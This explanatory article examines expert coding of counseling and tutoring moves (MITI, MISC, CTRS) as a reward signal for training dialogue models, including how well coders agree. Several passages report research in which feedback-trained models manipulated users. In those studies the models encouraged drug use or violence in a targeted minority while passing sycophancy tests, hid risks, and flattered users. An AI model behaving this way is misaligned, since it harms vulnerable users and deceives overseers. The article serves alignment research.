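# Expert coding of tutoring and counseling moves as a reward for single dialogue turns

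## Why score a single turn of tutoring or counseling

Researchers have long studied counseling and tutoring by coding what practitioners say. A trained coder listens to a recording or reads a transcript and uses a written scheme to label what the practitioner did, such as asking an open question, repeating the client's words, or giving the student the answer. Supervisors use the labels to coach practitioners, and researchers use them to check that practitioners in a trial delivered the intended treatment. Developers could use the same labels to train a dialogue model, meaning a language model that acts as a counselor or tutor. Each turn would get a score based on how an expert codes it, so developers wouldn't have to wait to see whether the client drank less or the student passed the exam.

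The source of the score matters because a student might dislike a turn that helps them learn. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* describes STEPS, an AI tutor that takes introductory chemistry students through problems with a structured series of questions. One student, confused about a step, wanted the answer and reported that "it just kept prompting me to think about an aspect of the question". A thumbs-down from that student would fairly record how the turn felt, but it wouldn't show whether the turn was bad. The student may have worked the step out five minutes later and remembered it in the exam, or may have been truly stuck and better helped by a worked step than another prompt.

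A score for a tutoring turn could come from the student's reaction, a later exam result, or an experienced teacher who reads the exchange and labels what the tutor did. The same options exist in counseling, where a client's immediate reaction can differ from the later outcome. A question about what drinking has done to a marriage can upset a client during the session, but the client may still be better off for it three months later.

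### Policies, rewards and horizons

A model's policy is its rule for choosing its next turn, given the conversation so far. In reinforcement learning, the model produces turns, some source assigns them numbers called rewards, and training adjusts the policy to make high rewards more likely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as a policy reaching a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it, and traces the problem to a mismatch between what the designers intend and what the reward specifies.

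Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a turn with what follows it as well as with its own reward. If r₁ is the reward for the present turn and r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for later ones, training pushes up the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves r₁ alone. A tutor model trained this way gets no credit for a question that pays off ten turns later, unless whoever scored the question allowed for the payoff in advance. It also gets no credit for flattering a student now in order to collect better ratings later, and this is the main attraction of the method.

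### The person's own rating

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users cost a provider almost nothing, but they reward how a turn felt, and in teaching a turn can feel worse even when the student learns more. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard to a fluent lecture or to an active class, where they tried the problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the next topic, and the handouts and solutions were identical. At the end of each class, the 149 students rated how much they had learned and took a test of the material. They felt that they had learned less from the active classes, by 0.56 standard deviations, but scored higher on the test, by 0.46. The students took the effort of working as a sign that they were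 learning badly.

The result does not hold for everyone. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they learned more in the active sessions, possibly because people with a degree and a year of medical school are better at judging their own learning. A tutor for beginners cannot count on students to judge their learning that well.

Direct answers raise a similar worry. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practiced fractions, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two fractions experiments, with 585 people in the final analysis, participants who had used the assistant solved an average of 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. The 61% of the assisted group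 who said they had mainly taken answers from it solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference between these two subgroups is only a correlation, but the overall drop comes from random assignment. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where students with an unrestricted assistant relied on it and learned too little for the exam, while teacher-guided limits on the assistant reduced the harm.

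Unlike a teacher, who can discount flattering or unfair ratings at the end of term, a training process reinforces whatever raises the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those labels, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising. In a task called therapy-talk, the simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging such behavior.

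The next experiment used more realistic users, only 2% of whom would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2% from cues in what they had told it, gave them the harmful encouragement, and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity looked the same as before training. Filtering the training conversations helped only in part. In a booking task, a second model removed harmful conversations before training. The trained model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all.

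Each therapy-talk conversation lasted a single turn, so the model had no later reward to plan for. The training was already myopic, and it still produced manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues concede the general point that shortening the horizon does not help when the reward for a single reply is wrongly high.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and small models. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what happens when the model cannot see which users want validation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. The model became more lenient with everyone, clearing at-fault posters 3 to 4 points more often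 for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection, since the rate at which the model cleared at-fault posters rose 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model targeted the validation-seekers, as in the 2024 experiments.

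*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that people trusted the flattering models more. OpenAI has had to roll back updates that were too flattering. *Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve users' well-being, treats this as a sign of how short-term approval affects training.

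### The later outcome

Rewarding the outcome itself seems like the most direct approach. For example, if counseling is meant to help a client drink less, the model would be rewarded when the client drinks less.

The first difficulty with measuring counseling outcomes is that it is expensive, because somebody has to find each client again after three or six months and measure their drinking. That visit yields one number for a whole course of conversations. With 100 clients and 40 counselor turns each, training has only 100 numbers for judging 4,000 turns, and each number also reflects the client's job, family and luck. Outcomes are easier to measure in tutoring because a quiz can follow within minutes, though a quiz at the end of class is only a stand-in for what students will remember. Training over longer stretches is also technically difficult. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of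 up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to add much to their results with one or two.

An outcome reward also creates a subtler problem with incentives, because it credits any route to the outcome, including pressure, deception, or making the client dependent on the model to stay sober. If the outcome is measured by the client's own report, the reward also credits whatever leads the client to under-report. Farquhar and colleagues show formally that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to control every later state and reward in the sequence, whereas myopic training limits the incentive to the current step. In one task from the 2024 experiments, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which improved their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call that setup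 unrealistic, and the later reward was still a rating, not a health outcome, but the mechanism would be the same with any delayed reward that a model can reach by steering the person. A model might also find a strategy of this kind that no counselor could recognize as harmful from the transcript.

### The expert's code

Researchers who test treatments have terms for judging a practitioner without waiting for the patient to recover. Treatment fidelity is how closely the practitioner delivers the treatment as its designers intended. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* divides fidelity into adherence, which is whether the practitioner used the right procedures, and competence, which is how well the practitioner used them. In surgery, adherence would mean choosing the right operation and competence would mean performing it skillfully. *Intervention Integrity in Mindfulness-Based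 Research* adds that neither guarantees the other. The chemistry tutor may be an example, since it kept to its questioning sequence with a student who, by the student's own account, needed something else. A code that only checked for questions would have given the tutor a high score.

On the counseling side, the main example is motivational interviewing (MI), a style that helps clients voice their own reasons for changing a behavior. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) recounts that he described MI in 1983 after a trial in which supervisors' ratings of therapists' empathy accounted for two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. The trial had only nine therapists. In MI, counselors ask open questions, affirm strengths, reflect back what the client means and summarize. *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, a guide from the network of MI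 trainers, also tells them to refrain from unsolicited advice and warnings. They listen for change talk, which favors changing, and sustain talk, which favors staying the same, and try to draw out more change talk. A conversation moves back and forth between engaging the client, agreeing on a focus, evoking motives and, if the client is ready, planning. By 2022 there had been more than 1,900 controlled trials involving MI. Miller, who is reviewing his own invention, reports that between two-thirds and three-quarters of them found significant benefits, with average effects in the small to medium range. He also describes an early failure in teaching MI, when trainees picked up the techniques and used them to maneuver clients into changing: "The words were there, but the music was wrong." He and his collaborator Stephen Rollnick have since insisted on a spirit of partnership and compassion.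 *From Persuasion to Partnership* warns that without this spirit, the skills can turn into manipulation.

A code for a motivational interviewing (MI) turn rewards doing what practitioners of the method expect to help. It takes longer to obtain than a thumbs-up but less time than a six-month follow-up. Miller calls human coding "time-intensive and expensive", particularly when coders must be reliable on individual responses, as a reward for single turns requires. Using a language model as the judge in place of a human coder would reduce the cost but introduce errors of its own.

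Using an expert coder also changes the incentive, because pleasing the client raises the model's reward only if the coder counts it as good practice. A coder has no reason to reward a reply that encourages drug use. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the particular outside rater who will score it, so it cannot tailor its flattery to that person. It can still exploit weaknesses that raters share. For example, a reply that sounds deeply empathic may score well whether or not it helps.

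The client's preferences can also influence an outside rater's score. Zhang and colleagues replaced their emotional reward with a separate model's rating of the whole dialogue. The rater did not know what the user wanted and was not told to favor agreement. Even so, among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement was 13 points higher when half the training pool sought validation than when none did, compared with a 17-point difference under the emotional reward. This is probably because the rater could read users' reactions in the transcript and gave higher scores when they seemed pleased. This is a reason to have coders who use a practice code score the counselor's turn before they see the client's reaction.

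Coders score each turn without knowing what came next. Under myopic training, the model has no reason beyond that score to act for the client's future, so any foresight in its behavior has to come from the coding scheme and the experience of the people who wrote it. The scheme can supply that foresight if coders can recognize good moves one turn at a time and if the moves that score well are the ones that help people later.

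## How the MITI scores a counselor's turn

Researchers and trainers usually check motivational interviewing with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, which *From Persuasion to Partnership* describes as the most widely used standard. The current version is 4.2.1. For the behavior counts, a coder tallies specific things the counselor does in a recording, such as asking a question or praising an effort. For the global scores, the coder rates the whole recording from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as empathy. A reward for single turns can use the behavior codes almost unchanged, but not the global scores. Without the global scores, a coder can miss whether the counselor is leading the client toward change or away from it.

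The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) gives the rules roughly in the order a coder needs them, beginning with those needed before the recording starts.

### The goal and the segment

The coder first needs to know the change goal, which is the behavior the counselor hopes to help the client change. Someone has to name it in advance, because the same sentence can be change talk under one goal and irrelevant under another. For example, "I need to quit smoking" is change talk if the goal is to stop smoking, but not if the goal is to make a decision about smoking. Under that second goal, "I need to make a decision" is change talk.

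Moyers and colleagues want the goal to be a behavior. They rule out goals such as becoming a better person because coders can't reliably tell which of a client's remarks favor them. They also think the MITI poorly suits a counselor who doesn't want to influence the client in either direction, or who spends the session only building rapport and settling on a topic. A developer who wanted to score a general counseling model this way would have to select conversations with a behavioral goal and name the goal of each. A client who wants help deciding whether to leave a marriage would probably fall outside the scheme.

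The coder then listens to a random 20-minute segment. Random selection matters most in clinical trials, where researchers want to draw conclusions about the treatment as a whole. When the developers tried longer segments, coders had trouble staying attentive and forming an overall impression. Global scores are harder to assign when a session is shorter than 10 minutes, and for conversations of two to five minutes Moyers and colleagues suggest using only the behavior counts. *From Persuasion to Partnership* treats 20 minutes as a minimum, but the manual only recommends it. Many chatbot conversations would be too short for the full instrument by either standard.

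### Volleys and utterances

A volley is an uninterrupted stretch of counselor speech, equivalent to one turn. It begins when the counselor starts to speak and ends when the client says something of substance. If the client murmurs "yeah" while the counselor is talking, the volley continues, but a "yeah" that answers a question ends it. Text chats are easy to divide into volleys because each counselor message is one.

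Next, the coder divides the volley into utterances, each of which is one complete thought. A coder who isn't sure whether to split a passage leaves it whole. An utterance gets at most one code, and each code counts only once per volley. If a counselor tells a client "You are worried about your drinking" and then asks whether it has been a problem before, the volley has two utterances, a reflection and a question. If the counselor asks four questions in one volley, the coder counts one. A volley that mixes simple and complex reflections gets a single Complex Reflection code. There are ten codes, but a volley can get at most eight, because it can get only one of the two reflection codes and one of the two persuasion codes.

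The MITI leaves plenty of a counselor's speech uncoded, including greetings, small talk, unfinished thoughts and announcements about what comes next in the session. It also doesn't code general sympathy, such as telling a client that it's hard to stop smoking, so a kind and sensible turn can receive no codes.

If a developer rewarded a model for each code, the once-per-volley rule would prevent extra reward for a second question or a third compliment in the same turn. A turn with several different codes would still receive more reward than a turn with one.

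### The ten behavior codes

The examples in this table are invented. They assume a client whose goal is to stop drinking on weeknights.

| Code | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Information | Neutral facts, feedback or professional opinion, without pressure to act | "Alcohol tends to make sleep lighter toward morning." |
| Persuade | An open attempt to change the client's mind or behavior, or advice that ignores the client's freedom to refuse it | "You'd feel much better if you stopped drinking on weeknights." |
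| Persuade with Permission | The same, when the client has asked for it or agreed to it, or when the wording leaves the client free to ignore it | After the client asks for advice: "I'd stop keeping beer in the house." |
| Question | Any question, open or closed | "How many nights a week do you drink?" |
| Simple Reflection | A statement that returns what the client said with little or no added meaning | After "I'm sick of waking up foggy": "You're tired of the foggy mornings." |
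| Complex Reflection | A statement that adds substantial meaning or emphasis | After the same remark: "You miss feeling like yourself at work." |
| Affirm | A specific, genuine comment on the client's strengths, efforts, intentions or worth | "You turned down two rounds on Friday, and that took determination." |
| Seeking Collaboration | A genuine attempt to share power or draw on the client's expertise, including a request for permission to advise | "Would it be all right if we talked about sleep?" |
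| Emphasizing Autonomy | A statement that clearly leaves the decision with the client | "Whether you cut down is up to you." |
| Confront | Direct and unmistakable disagreement, correction, blame, shaming, warning or doubt about the client's honesty | "You call that cutting down?" |

The MI-adherent codes are Affirm, Seeking Collaboration and Emphasizing Autonomy, and the MI non-adherent codes are Persuade and Confront. The other five codes belong to neither group, so a counselor who asks permission before giving advice gets an adherent code for asking and avoids a non-adherent code for the advice.

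Small differences in wording can change the code. In one of the manual's examples, a counselor who calls cardiac rehab the best choice for most people in the client's situation is giving information, but one who calls it the best choice for "you" is persuading. "You're worried about your sleep" is a reflection, while "Are you worried about your sleep?" is a question. The MITI no longer separates open questions from closed ones, although MI training emphasizes the difference. Coders instead consider the quality of the questions when they assign the global scores.

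When in doubt, coders mostly have to choose the less impressive code. They choose Simple Reflection over Complex Reflection, and any other code over an MI-adherent one. Within the adherent group, Emphasizing Autonomy ranks highest, then Seeking Collaboration, then Affirm, and a doubtful case gets the lower of the two candidates. Moyers and colleagues explain that affirmations are easy for the interviewer to give, while a real statement about autonomy is harder to produce and matters more to the theory. An affirmation still has to be specific to be coded, so praise for the ideas a client has just come up with for drinking less gets a code, but "You did great!" does not. If a counselor keeps repeating an affirmation, coders typically stop counting it after the second or third time.

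Some of the rules for ambiguous remarks also favor the counselor. Coders count a remark that could be either persuasion or information as information, and they give no code to one that could be either a confrontation or a reflection. Tone of voice usually distinguishes a confrontation from a reflection, but a chat log doesn't record tone, so a sentence like "You lost your license because you drove drunk" could be a sympathetic summary or a scolding.

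### One client sentence and three replies

Suppose the same client says, "I know the drinking is wrecking my sleep, but those beers are the only part of the day when my boss and my kids aren't after me." The first half is change talk and the second half is sustain talk. Here are three ways the counselor could answer, with a slash between utterances.

| Reply | Codes |
|---|---|
| A. "You need an hour that belongs to you, and you've been paying for it at three in the morning. / What else has given you that kind of break?" | Complex Reflection, Question |
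| B. "Those beers are your one escape. / You keep turning up for your kids and your job even when you're worn out. / What would you miss most if you gave them up?" | Complex Reflection, Affirm, Question |
| C. "Alcohol tends to make sleep lighter toward morning. / You need to stop drinking on weeknights. / A cup of tea would relax you just as well." | Giving Information, Persuade |

Counselors often restate something only to introduce a question, as in "You mentioned your sleep, so how is it now?", and coders ignore such restatements. The first sentence of reply A, however, adds enough meaning to count as a reflection in its own right. In reply C, the second and third utterances are both persuasion, but coders count Persuade only once. A coder might also hear the opening fact about sleep as part of the argument for stopping and give the whole reply a single Persuade.

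Suppose a developer built a reward from these codes by adding a point for each MI-adherent code and subtracting one for each non-adherent code. Reply A would score 0, B would score 1, and C would score −1. The formula penalizes the lecture in C, but it also scores B above A, even though B picks out the client's reason for drinking, praises the client, and asks for more reasons to drink. Reply A acknowledges the same reason but ends with the downside of drinking. Moyers and colleagues don't propose such a formula, and they use the global scores to address the problem in B.

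### The global scores

Coders start each of the four global scores at 3 and move up or down according to their impression of the whole segment. They generally don't give a 5 if the segment contains prominent examples of poor practice. The two relational scores, Partnership and Empathy, concern the counselor's relationship with the client. The two technical scores, Cultivating Change Talk and Softening Sustain Talk, concern how the counselor handles the client's arguments for and against change. Moyers, Rowell and colleagues (2016) explain in *The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* that the fourth version added ratings for this attention to client language.

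For Partnership, a counselor who plays the expert for most of the session gets a 1. A 5 requires the counselor to share power so actively that the client's contributions substantially shape the conversation. Empathy measures how well the counselor grasps the client's point of view, which Moyers and colleagues distinguish from warmth and sympathy. A counselor who accurately understands what the client has said but mostly stays with the explicit content gets a 4. A 5 requires the counselor to show an understanding of what the client means but hasn't yet said.

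A counselor gets a 1 on Cultivating Change Talk for showing no particular interest in what the client says in favor of changing, for example by taking a history for the whole session or by supplying the reasons for change instead of drawing them from the client. A counselor gets a 5 for a marked and consistent effort to deepen and strengthen those statements. Moyers and colleagues note that a session can be highly empathic and clinically appropriate and still score low here.

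Softening Sustain Talk is the score that reply B would lower. Counselors do well on it by not lingering on the reasons against changing. They do badly if they give the barriers a lot of attention, even with good open questions, accurate reflections and sincere affirmations. Twenty minutes of replies like B would earn many good behavior codes but a score of 1 or 2 on this scale. A decisional balance exercise, in which the counselor helps the client explore both sides equally, would also score low unless the counselor recovers later in the session. Reply A uses a technique the manual recommends for a high score, a double-sided reflection that ends on the side of change.

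Counselors can't simply avoid sustain talk, though. Moyers and colleagues discuss a training session called Rounder, in which the counselor's first 12 responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, and the client then produces more of it. Later in the session, after establishing a partnership, the same counselor softens sustain talk very well. Moyers and colleagues write that counselors who try to soften it without first building collaboration often fail, and they tell coders to judge the pattern over the whole session. A coder who scored each of the first 12 responses separately for softening would have marked them down, although those responses may have made the later softening possible.

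### Effort and the client's response

When Moyers and colleagues revised the manual, they added an instruction not to penalize counselors whose clients offer no change talk despite the counselor's efforts. A similar rule covers sustain talk. If the client never argues against change, the coder can't know whether the counselor prevented such arguments or the client had none, so the coder may still give a high score. Moyers and colleagues accept that some of these ratings will be "dubiously high".

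This is useful in a reward. A model that gave the client a good opening to talk about change would be rewarded even if the client didn't take it. The model would also have less to gain from pressing the client to say the right words than if the reward were for change talk itself.

The MITI doesn't fully separate the counselor's effort from the client's response. Coders hear the client's answers, and for Softening Sustain Talk the manual tells them to consider the pattern and momentum of the client's language. A stubborn client could lower the rating of a counselor who did everything well, much as users' reactions seem to have swayed Zhang and colleagues' outside rater. Behavior codes are easier to protect from this influence because a coder can usually assign them before seeing the client's answer.

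### Summary scores and thresholds

At the end of the segment, the coder combines the tallies and ratings into summary scores:

- Relational score = (Partnership + Empathy) / 2
- Technical score = (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) / 2
- Percent complex reflections = complex reflections / all reflections
- Reflection-to-question ratio = all reflections / all questions

The MITI also totals MI-adherent and MI non-adherent codes separately. A counselor who asked 12 questions and made 6 reflections, 4 of them complex, would have a reflection-to-question ratio of 0.5 and 67% complex reflections.

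The last column of the table gives an idea of how ordinary practitioners score. It averages scores from *Virtual Standardized Patients vs Academic Training for Learning Motivational Interviewing Skills* (Reger, Norr and colleagues, 2020), taken before any training in the study. The researchers recorded 120 health care professionals at a veterans' hospital system and a military treatment facility, each in a 20-minute interview with an actor playing a patient. Most had some earlier exposure to MI, but few used it regularly.

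| Summary score | Fair | Good | Professionals in Reger and colleagues, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 3.5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Technical | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Percent complex reflections | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1:1 | 2:1 | 0.56:1 |

On average, these professionals asked nearly two questions for every reflection and fell short of fair practice on both scores based on global ratings. Yet their percentage of complex reflections passed the threshold for good practice. That percentage doesn't depend on how often someone reflects, so a counselor who made one complex reflection in 20 minutes and no simple ones would score 100%. All the participants then took a short online course, and half of them also practiced for 45 minutes with a computerized patient. That half improved to 3.6 on the relational score, 3.0 on the technical score and 0.87 reflections per question,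 but their percentage of complex reflections barely changed.

The thresholds rest on expert opinion and, as Moyers and colleagues state, lack normative or other validity data. They advise using the thresholds alongside other evidence. Elsewhere in the manual, they write that there is enough empirical evidence to keep the thresholds for complex reflections and for the ratio, so those two may be somewhat better supported. They set no thresholds for the adherent and non-adherent totals because they had no data for them. *From Persuasion to Partnership* adds that several studies found clients responding as MI theory predicts even when their practitioners missed the thresholds. A developer therefore has no reason to give a model a bonus for reaching 50% complex reflections rather than 49%.

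### What a coder can judge on one turn

A coder can apply the behavior codes to a single turn after reading the conversation before it. The coder needs the client's last remark to tell a simple reflection from a complex one, and needs to know how often the counselor has already repeated an affirmation. Permission to give advice can last several minutes, so advice that looks like persuasion without permission may have been invited a few turns earlier. In rare cases the coder would also need the next turn, because the manual lets a counselor get permission shortly after giving the advice.

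The MITI's ratios don't work on a single turn. A volley can earn at most one reflection code and one question code, so its reflection-to-question ratio can only be 0, 1 or undefined. Its percentage of complex reflections can only be 0, 100 or undefined. Rewarding one ideal kind of turn doesn't solve this. A model that always reflected and then asked a question would end every session at 1:1, which is only fair practice. To reach 2:1, it would have to leave the question out of half its turns. Whether the counselor should ask a question now therefore depends partly on how many they have already asked, which no behavior code records.

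A global score rates a whole segment, so coders have no principled way to divide a 4 for Partnership among 40 turns. The manual contains hints of how a coder might judge direction one turn at a time. Next to some of its sample replies, Moyers and colleagues note whether the reply would raise or lower a global score. In one example, a client isn't ready to check their blood sugar every day but could do it once a week. A reply that picks up the weekly check is only a simple reflection, but it would raise the score for Cultivating Change Talk. A reply about how hard it is to test every day is a complex reflection, but it would lower the score for Softening Sustain Talk. The second reply adds to the count of complex reflections even though it has a worse effect on the direction of the conversation. A developer could ask coders for a judgment like this on every turn, but it would be an addition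 to the MITI, which doesn't score direction turn by turn.

### The MISC codes the client too

An older instrument, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), does record direction. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008), in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, date it to 1997 and describe it as a way of evaluating the quality of MI from recordings. According to *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, the MISC's more than 30 variables made it laborious and expensive to use, which led to the shorter, simpler MITI. CASAA, the addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, publishes both codes. Its page *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* says that the shorter version omits, among other things, any measure of the client's change talk.

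*Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, describes a version in which coders go through a session three times, first to give global ratings, then to divide the speech into utterances, and finally to code each counselor and client utterance. Client statements about the target behavior fall into categories such as desire, ability, reason, need and commitment, and each gets a plus if it favors change or a minus if it favors staying the same. In the example above, the client's statement about wrecked sleep would get a plus and the one about the hour of peace would get a minus. The same code can count several times in one volley, and the coding preserves the order of events, so researchers can study what clients tend to say after a given counselor move.

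The MISC also gives counselor reflections a plus or minus sign. Reply A reflects both sides of the client's ambivalence, so it would get a plus and a minus, while the reflection in reply B would get only a minus. Coders can make this distinction from a single turn, but the MITI's behavior codes don't include it. A developer could also use the MISC to calculate the share of the client's change language that favors change. Using that share as a reward would reward the model for the client's response rather than its own effort.

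The MISC and MITI manuals share some authors but code some replies differently. When a client calls herself an awful mother and the counselor replies that she isn't, that she's a great mother, Houck and colleagues code the reply as Confront in the MISC because the counselor disagrees with the client. Moyers and colleagues code an almost identical reply as Affirm in the MITI. "Way to go" is an affirmation in the MISC but gets no code in the MITI. A model trained on the MITI would learn to reassure a despairing parent in a way that the MISC counts as a fault.

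### The CTRS rates whole sessions

Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps patients examine and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviors, has its own standard instrument, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021). The psychiatrist Aaron Beck and his colleague Jeffrey Young first drew it up in 1980. A rater scores each of its 11 items from 0 to 6 for the whole session, so the maximum is 66. Six items cover general skills, such as setting an agenda, understanding the patient and pacing the session. The other five cover the therapist's strategy and technique, including homework.

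Parts of the CTRS overlap with MI. A therapist who mainly debates, lectures or cross-examines gets a 0 for guided discovery, the item about helping patients reach their own conclusions. Raters also judge the therapist's strategy for change by its quality, regardless of whether change occurred, and they allow for how difficult the patient seems.

Young and Beck's Cognitive Therapy Scale would be much harder than the MITI to turn into a reward for single turns, because most of its items describe how parts of a session fit together. To get full marks on the agenda item, the therapist has to agree on target problems with the patient, set priorities among them and then follow the plan. Full marks on homework require the therapist to review last week's assignment and tailor the next one to the patient. A rater can't judge either item from one turn. Young and Beck also warn of a halo effect, in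 which raters who think well of a therapist mark every item high.

The Beck Institute revised the scale after 45 trained clinicians watched the same session and gave it nearly as many different scores. The new version, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022; not the Miller who founded MI), shortens the range to 0 to 3 and lists yes-or-no questions under each item. For the agenda item, the rater checks whether the therapist linked the session to the previous one, asked about important events since then and reviewed the patient's action plan.

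## How far coders agree, and what disagreement does to a reward

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same material the same scores. If coders disagreed as much as the Beck Institute's clinicians did, a model trained on their scores would be rewarded differently depending on who rated it. In motivational interviewing, coders agree very well on some things, such as whether the counselor asked a question, and hardly at all on others, including some that matter most to the theory. They also tend to agree less about single utterances than about session totals, which is a problem when the reward is based on single turns.

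### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of utterances that two coders label the same way, but this percentage can be high by chance. Lord, Can and colleagues (2015), in *Advancing Methods for Reliably Assessing Motivational Interviewing Fidelity*, found that 82% of client utterances in 148 sessions were neutral, favoring neither change nor staying the same. Two coders who each labeled a random 82% of client utterances neutral, without listening to any, would agree on whether an utterance was neutral 70% of the time.

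Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the proportion of items on which the coders agree and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, for ratings and counts. There are several versions. In the one that Lord and colleagues used, each coder scores every session, and the ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between sessions:

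ICC = session variance / (session variance + coder variance + residual variance)

Coder variance is high when some coders consistently score higher than others, and residual variance covers the remaining disagreement. Suppose one coder counts 4, 10 and 16 reflections in three sessions and another counts 8, 14 and 20. The ordinary correlation between their counts is 1 because both rise by six from each session to the next, but the ICC is 0.82 because the second coder always counts four more.

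MI researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent, and Lord and colleagues apply the same bands to kappa. The bands come from a 1994 paper by Domenic Cicchetti. Dunn, Darnell and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors?*, point out that researchers seldom cite his earlier advice to decide how much reliability a particular purpose needs.

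### Which codes coders agree on

Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Assessing the Integrity of Motivational Interviewing Interventions*, tested an early version of the MISC on 86 recordings of counseling for smokers. Two graduate students coded 20 minutes of each recording, and the researchers measured agreement on the 50 that both students had coded. They report in the abstract that 75% of the global ratings and 44% of the behavior counts were in the good to excellent range. Their item-by-item results are lower. Only 7 of the 12 global ratings (58%) had a good or excellent ICC, and the share reaches 75% only if ratings with a fair ICC are included. Of the 30 behavior codes with an ICC, 11 (37%) were good or excellent.

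The students agreed closely on closed questions, with an ICC of 0.90. The ICC for Confront was 0 because whenever one student coded a confrontation, the other coded something else. Confrontations were very rare in these sessions, and the researchers suspect that the students encountered too few to learn to code them consistently. Lord and colleagues also found low agreement on rare codes. They note that with so few cases, a few disagreements can ruin the estimate, so the true reliability could lie almost anywhere. This may be why Emphasize Control, the MISC's counterpart to Emphasizing Autonomy, had a perfect ICC in the 2003 study and an ICC of 0.03 in Lord and colleagues' study.

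The MITI has fewer codes for coders to confuse. *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* (Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) reports the reliability of a professional coding group in Stockholm that used version 3.1. The table compares session-level ICCs from the three studies. A dash means the researchers did not report a comparable figure.

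| Code or rating | Moyers and colleagues, 2003 (MISC) | Lord and colleagues (MISC) | Beckman and colleagues (MITI 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Giving information | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Simple reflections | – | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Complex reflections | – | – | 0.75 |
| Affirm | 0.38 | about 0.80 | – |
| Advice without permission | 0.03 | 0.75 | – |
| Confront | 0.00 | 0.30 | – |
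| All MI-consistent codes together | 0.81 | – | 0.82 |
| All MI-inconsistent codes together | 0.51 | – | 0.58 |
| Empathy (global) | 0.77 | – | 0.69 |

Coders can agree well on a code in one team and poorly in another, so a developer can't assume that new coders will match the published reliability of Affirm. Agreement is steadier when codes are combined. In the 2003 study, the MI-consistent codes reached 0.81 as a group, even though several of them had poor agreement individually. The researchers also found that coders struggled to separate reflections of the client's feelings from other reflections. When they merged the two kinds, agreement became good or excellent for every type of reflection except summaries.

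Merging codes loses detail. *Assessing Competence in the Use of Motivational Interviewing* reports that the first version of the MITI captured 59% of the variability in the longer MISC. But a reward may not need all that detail. Suppose every MI-adherent code earns one point, persuasion subtracts one, and information carries no penalty. Mistaking an affirmation for an attempt to seek collaboration then leaves the reward unchanged, while mistaking persuasion for information raises it. A developer should therefore measure agreement on the reward itself as well as on the codes behind it.

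The Stockholm coders agreed least on two global ratings, Evocation and Direction, each with an ICC of 0.44. Evocation covers drawing out the client's own reasons for change, and Direction covers keeping the session on the target behavior. The behavior counts don't record direction, so a developer who needs it judged would be relying on some of the least reliable ratings.

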